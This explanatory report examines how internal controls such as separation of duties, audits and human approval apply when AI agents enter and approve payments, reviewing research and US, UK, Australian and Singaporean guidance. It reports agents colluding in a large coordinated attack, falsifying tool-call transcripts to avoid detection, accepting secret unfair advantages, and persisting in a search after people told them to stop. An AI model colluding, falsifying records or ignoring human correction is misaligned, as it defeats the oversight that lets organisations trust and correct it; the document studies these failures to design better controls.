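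A conspiracy of 700 employees would be hard to sustain, because any of them could gain by exposing it. Such distrust did not stop these agents from cooperating. More than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined it. Some ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Around 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, which may have made cooperation easier. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators did not examine whether that training led them to cooperate here.

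The prospect of detection affected the agents but did not make them stop. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify the record. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified tool calls. All the falsified calls they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification.

### Refusing and reporting

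Researchers have measured whether agents refuse to join in wrongdoing more directly than whether they report it.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two strategy games a secret advantage over the other players and described it as unfair. Ten of 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when the offer used neutral wording, they accepted 49–100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool. Accepting an advantage in a game is less worrying than accepting one at work, but a refusal that depends on the word "unfair" offers little protection because real offers seldom include it.

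An agent needed a partner's consent to use the advantage, so a single refusal could block it. GPT-4.1 always accepted one of the tools but usually chose Claude as its partner. Claude refused, so only 3% of those alliances formed.

The evidence on reporting is less direct. Wang's agents often escalated when a human client hinted at a job, which shows that they can recognize and report an improper offer. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes WhistleBench, a dataset for testing how readily a model sends information to a compliance team, an authority or the media without the user's instruction. The dataset measures general willingness to disclose, and an agent might behave differently when the wrongdoer is another agent.

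The Hugging Face investigation gives some reason to worry about using agents as auditors. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze the transcripts, and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Agents may also be less willing than people to punish one another. In games where players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, people punished others 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every language model in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewarded more often than it punished. In a similar game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. If agents seldom retaliate,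 reporting could work better among them than among people, who often stay silent about what they witness for fear of retaliation.

A company can make reporting violations part of an agent's job instead of relying on the agent to do it on its own initiative. The agent's instructions can say who receives the reports and give examples of what to report. The company should then test the instructions by planting violations, because agents may overlook real problems or report harmless ones.

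### Substitutes for punishment

Training can change an agent's behavior even if the agent faces no penalties once deployed. Luo and colleagues trained their model with rewards that depended on evidence. A correct verdict based on the complete log earned +1, and an incorrect one −1. Without the log, rejecting the partner's work earned 0 and accepting it earned −1, even if the work was correct. Skipping the check therefore never earned a positive reward, however competent the partner was.

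After training, collusion fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss of performance on the agents' own tasks. When agents could send complete logs, acceptances backed by a log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so the agents had not simply learned to reject everything. A trained agent also kept following the rule when its partner was untrained. This is strong evidence for one model in one game, where software could easily tell whether the log had arrived. The method is harder to apply when the quality of a check is a matter of judgment. Rewarding correct outcomes alone would teach agents to skip the check.

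Revoking an agent's permissions does part of what firing a dishonest clerk does. Both remove access, but firing the clerk also warns his colleagues, while other agents don't find out about a revocation unless somebody tells them. Telling them may make some models more compliant. In the procurement test, news that another party had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, but it made little difference to GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model.

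Cahyono's results suggest that the company should also examine the memories of the agents that remain. Deleting only part of the memory often left the collusion in place. The company can reset an agent completely, which an employer can't do to a person, but a reset can't remove a disposition that is in the weights.

A third substitute is to penalize the company that deploys the agent or the developer that trained it. The people who run those companies can respond to deterrence by choosing a better model, narrowing its permissions or paying for human review, so Becker's formula applies to them. If a company saves $50,000 a year by skipping human review, and doing so creates a 2% annual chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is only $20,000 and the company has a financial reason to skip the review. Penalizing only the deploying company would give the developer less reason to fix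 faults that only the developer can correct.

Even a well-chosen penalty on the company can backfire if the agent learns the amount. Okamoto and colleagues recommend not mentioning fines in instructions to models that treat them as a business cost. The company's managers need to know the size of the fine, while the agent needs a clear rule and, where possible, a gate that enforces it.

### Controls that never relied on fear

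Some controls designed for human staff lose much of their force with AI agents, which have nothing to lose. Threats of dismissal and prosecution are the clearest examples. Rewards for informants are also weaker, because an agent has no use for the money. Requiring a second signature loses part of its value too. A clerk may decide not to submit a false invoice because he expects the manager to notice it, but an agent may submit it anyway, and the approver then has to catch it.

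Spending limits, narrow permissions and single-use approvals work without deterrence, because software enforces them. Reconciliation also still finds errors.

Random audits change the most when agents replace human staff. Suppose the manufacturer makes 10,000 payments a year and audits 5% of them. With human staff, the audits may discourage fraud in the payments that aren't checked. With agents that make mistakes in 1% of payments, an audit that catches every error in its sample would find about five of the 100 errors and leave the rest in place. But if those five share a cause, such as a misleading instruction, correcting it can fix every agent that uses the instruction.

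## What standards, regulators and auditors require

Suppose an auditor finds that one of the manufacturer's agents entered a $4,800 invoice and another approved it. The auditor has to decide whether the second agent's approval counts as review by a second party. Few laws or standards address this directly, because their drafters had employees and fixed software in mind. Most require an identifiable person to be accountable for the result, which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each payment.

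Laws can explicitly require human approvers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 generally forbids acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a street camera, unless at least two "natural persons" have separately confirmed it, so an AI agent could not be either of them. Rules on payments and accounts seldom state so explicitly that approvers must be human.

### Individuals and processes in NIST's controls

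NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues the security controls that US federal agencies use, and many companies follow it voluntarily. Its control AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent that pays suppliers on a clerk's behalf is such a process, so AC-6 applies to it.

AC-5, on separation of duties, is less clear. It requires an organization to identify which duties of "individuals" need separating and to set access rights to match. NIST's explanation includes dividing functions among different individuals or roles, so a company could argue that an agent fills a role. That argument is weaker under AC-3(2), a stricter control, because NIST's explanation of it calls for approval by two authorized individuals. NIST's standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems include AC-5 and AC-6, but none of its standard sets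 includes AC-3(2), so an organization has to decide to add it.

On a cautious reading, an agent acts for an existing individual and doesn't count as an additional one. A payment then involves two individuals if the entering agent works for the clerk and the approving agent works for the manager, but only one if both agents work for the clerk. This reading matches a rule that compares operators, though it doesn't show whether the manager ever looked at the invoice.

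In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center is seeking comments, not setting requirements, on problems such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's so that the human can authorize what it does. NIST thus expects people to approve some actions but has not specified which.

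### Approving entries under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the US to assess every year whether their internal control over financial reporting works. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports, and larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on the controls. No AI agent can take over those duties. The law is more flexible further down the organization, where it requires reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization", so managers can authorize a whole class of transactions in advance.

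Companies have used that flexibility for decades. Accounting software commonly compares an invoice with the order and the delivery note and releases the payment if all three match, without anyone approving the individual invoice. So the second party can be software that applies a fixed rule, as long as someone with authority approved the rule and the company controls changes to it.

An agent that uses judgment doesn't fit easily into the audit rules for either human or automated controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets out these rules in its standard AS 2201. When a person performs a control, the auditor considers whether that person has the "necessary authority and competence". When a control is automated, the auditor can often test less, because a program does the same thing every time until somebody changes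 it. An agent has no qualifications or experience for the auditor to ask about, and it may answer the same request differently on two occasions, as the models in Jing's tests often did.

An auditor would probably have to sample the agent's decisions, as with an employee, and check for changes to its model and instructions, as with software. Sampling can miss errors, since an approver that accepts one bad invoice in 20 would still reject all 60 bad invoices in a test about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The company may need to test again after a model update.

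The PCAOB has not settled how auditors should treat such an approver. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, notes that the board has no formal AI standard and that its clearest written signal is a staff paper from July 2024. In 2026, under a new chairman, the board asked for comments on its plans through 2030, including how to update its standards for AI in financial reporting. Dozens of the comment letters named AI and private equity's growing role in accounting as top risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says the board's chief auditor is setting up a process for consultations on novel AI questions.

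Existing rules on evidence apply to companies that use agents. According to PCAOB staff guidance, auditors have to understand how a company's transactions are "initiated, authorized, processed, recorded, and reported". If agents initiate and authorize an entry, the company has to be able to explain how. For the $4,800 invoice, it would have to keep the documents each agent read, each agent's instructions, the model version, and exactly what the approver saw, in a log that someone can check for missing records.

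The audit firm EY writes that many organizations can control the final output of an AI system but can't consistently show how it was produced. Some may not know that AI prepares part of their work. The CAQ (2026), a body that represents US audit firms, warns of "invisible AI" in everyday accounting software, which can affect how work reaches reviewers. A company that doesn't know an AI model drafted an entry can't decide who should check it.

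### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Most listed companies assess their controls against a 2013 framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five US accounting and auditing associations. COSO's February 2026 guidance on applying the framework to generative AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validating. It also recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for what it does. Prompts and thresholds need the same care as other controlled settings, because a small edit to an AI approver's instructions can change thousands of approvals.

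The guidance also suggests cross-checking outputs "across independent models" to find inconsistencies, bias or drift. But models from different developers can still make correlated errors, as the fact-checking experiment showed.

Emett and colleagues describe the established advice on separating duties in accounting systems as still necessary, though they don't repeat it. A company that adds a model to review entries therefore still needs its existing maker-checker rules. When the guidance recommends a specific review, it often calls for a person to do it. Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI* lists human review when a model has low confidence in the data it extracted, and dual review of each use before it goes live. For agents that coordinate work, companies should simulate changes to task routing and document the expected route so that they can spot deviations.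 In the manufacturer's case, the company could use a documented route to find an invoice that reached the payment agent without passing the approver.

UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo blog on assurance, draws the firmest conclusion from COSO's guidance, arguing that the human reviewer is the control itself and "not a formality". Review can still range from redoing all of the AI's work in high-risk cases to sampling it in others. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* similarly advises companies to set the level of human review, approval and separation of duties by the risk of each use. Under that approach, an agent might approve a $40 stationery order alone, while a person would need to approve a large year-end adjustment.

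### Agents that move money in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, has addressed agents more directly than the US bodies have. On November 24, 2026, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives guidance to firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or make investments, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

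Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the agent or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks this creates, and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress. None of the expectations Albu lists requires a person to approve each payment.

This follows from the UK regime, which makes each senior manager personally accountable for a defined part of the business and requires them to be able to show that they took reasonable steps. The consultancy PA Consulting points out that the regime has never required managers to do everything themselves and already accommodates delegation and outsourcing. In December 2025, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing (*Agentic AI race by British banks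 raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025).

In *Renaissance at market speed*, a speech on wholesale finance, the FCA's chief executive told firms that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". He left open what good practice looks like when no person is in the loop, or when no one can understand why a system made a trade.

Firms also have to prepare for customers' agents. Albu reports that a firm should work out how it will recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept agent-instructed payments and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes two ways to give an agent authority. The customer can approve every transaction or let the agent act within limits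 set in advance.

With preset limits, the customer approves a class of payments, much as a manager does under a general authorization. UK law may not fully support this yet. Regulations from 2017 require the customer's explicit consent to initiate a payment, and Payment Expert (2026) describes them as designed for humans making deliberate decisions. Existing rules on standing payment authorities cover part of the problem, but in March 2026 it was still unclear how they apply to an agent acting on its own in many settings. In October, the FCA said it planned a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

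The FCA has long said that it will not write AI-specific rules. Instead, it publishes examples of good practice and areas for improvement, including those in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples. A UK firm that lets one agent approve another's payments is therefore probably not breaking a specific rule, but its senior manager would have to defend the decision if money went missing.

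### The Australian and Singaporean guidance

In their Australian study, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute examined who is in a position to apply each control. They reviewed research and consulted companies that use or sell agents, including marketplaces, insurers and financial firms. They traced how conditions such as a shared base model lead to particular failures, and matched each failure with controls that prevent it, limit the damage or test whether the other controls work. The report doesn't prescribe a set of controls, and the government that funded it has not committed to acting on it.

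Its main distinction is how much common governance binds the agents:

| Tier | Example | Who can impose a second approval |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | The manufacturer's invoice and payment agents | The manufacturer |
| Several organizations under shared rules | Buyers' and suppliers' agents on one marketplace | The marketplace, or the members by agreement |
| Open environment | An unknown agent that emails an invoice | Nobody for both sides; each can only check its own |

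A company can move from the first tier to a later one without noticing. If it builds an agent to deal with human suppliers and a supplier starts using its own agent, the system includes an agent the company doesn't govern. The supplier's agent can't count as the second party in the company's controls, even if it confirms the invoice.

Reid and colleagues include separation of duties among the existing practices that organizations can extend to agents, along with narrow permissions, audit trails and supplier checks. But they warn that shared flaws and the lack of deterrence limit how far practices for human staff can be applied to agents. They want a responsible party to be identifiable for every agent, its actions and its limits. They treat an agent run by a vendor as jointly deployed by the company and the vendor, so it remains subject to the company's governance.

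The companies consulted seldom connected agents deliberately across business functions. Customer-facing agents often hand over the whole task, so only one is active at a time. Many compliance departments may therefore not yet have considered whether one agent is allowed to approve another's work.

Reid and colleagues recommend, among other guidance, a 2026 framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The voluntary framework asks companies to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one, and to check that this oversight still works over time. Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that cover agents and would make boards and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk.

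### What vendors advise

Microsoft, which sells tools for building agents, advises customers to use separate agents where the work crosses a security or compliance boundary. Following this advice doesn't by itself satisfy a regulator. Separate agents support least privilege, because an agent that handles payroll doesn't need access to supplier records. But the two agents may still share a model and an operator, so separating them doesn't make one a suitable approver for the other.

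Companies can be just as vague about who approves, as Amazon was when it announced its peer-review rule after the Kiro incident. A company that requires peer review should at least specify whether an agent can be a peer.

### When the approver is a person

Requiring a human approver satisfies the strictest reading of these rules, but the approval is worth little if the person doesn't read the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. A user who approves requests that often gets used to saying yes, although the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

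Many users stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's data from earlier that year, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. These users were supervising agents that worked for them, so their behavior is poor evidence of how an independent approver, such as the manager in the supplier payment, would act.

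Anthropic responded to the repeated prompts by letting a model decide most of them. In Anthropic's own tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. This may be better than a tired user who approves everything, but it replaces a human check that an auditor may be relying on.

Reid and colleagues describe several ways human review breaks down. Reviewers come to trust automated outputs and stop forming their own view. They also tire of repeated requests and start approving them by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. These problems can continue for a long time before a serious error gets through.

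The volume of work makes it worse. Suppose the manufacturer's agents prepare 2,000 accounting entries a day, and a careful check takes three minutes.

| Share of entries a person reviews | Hours needed for careful checks | Time per entry for one reviewer with 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 13.5 seconds |
| 10% | 10 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 4% | 4 | 5 minutes 37 seconds |

At $50 an hour, checking everything would cost $5,000 a day and take more than 13 people. Software companies already face a similar problem. In a 2025 analysis of more than 10,000 developers, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, while review time rose 91%. This is an association, and other differences between the teams may explain some of it.

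Reid and colleagues recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review only those that are novel, irreversible or likely to have a large effect. This is the only affordable option in the table, but people can exploit the sorting rule. If only payments above $5,000 are reviewed, a dishonest supplier can avoid review by splitting a $48,000 invoice into ten of $4,800. A gate should therefore also add up each supplier's invoices over time and send a random sample of small payments for review.

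They also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, based on measures such as how long requests wait, how long each review takes, and how often the reviewer overrules the agent. When requests exceed the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This reduces the savings from using agents, and a company should account for that before deploying them.

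The most useful test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose the company adds 40 false invoices to the manager's queue over a month. If she catches 36 when she has plenty of time but only 22 at her normal workload, then 14 of the misses come from the workload and 4 from the difficulty of the task. More training might help her catch the 4, but catching the 14 would require fewer requests or more reviewers. An auditor could also use the result as evidence that the approval works, which a log of approvals can't provide.

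Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, because telling it that it is wrong may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search.
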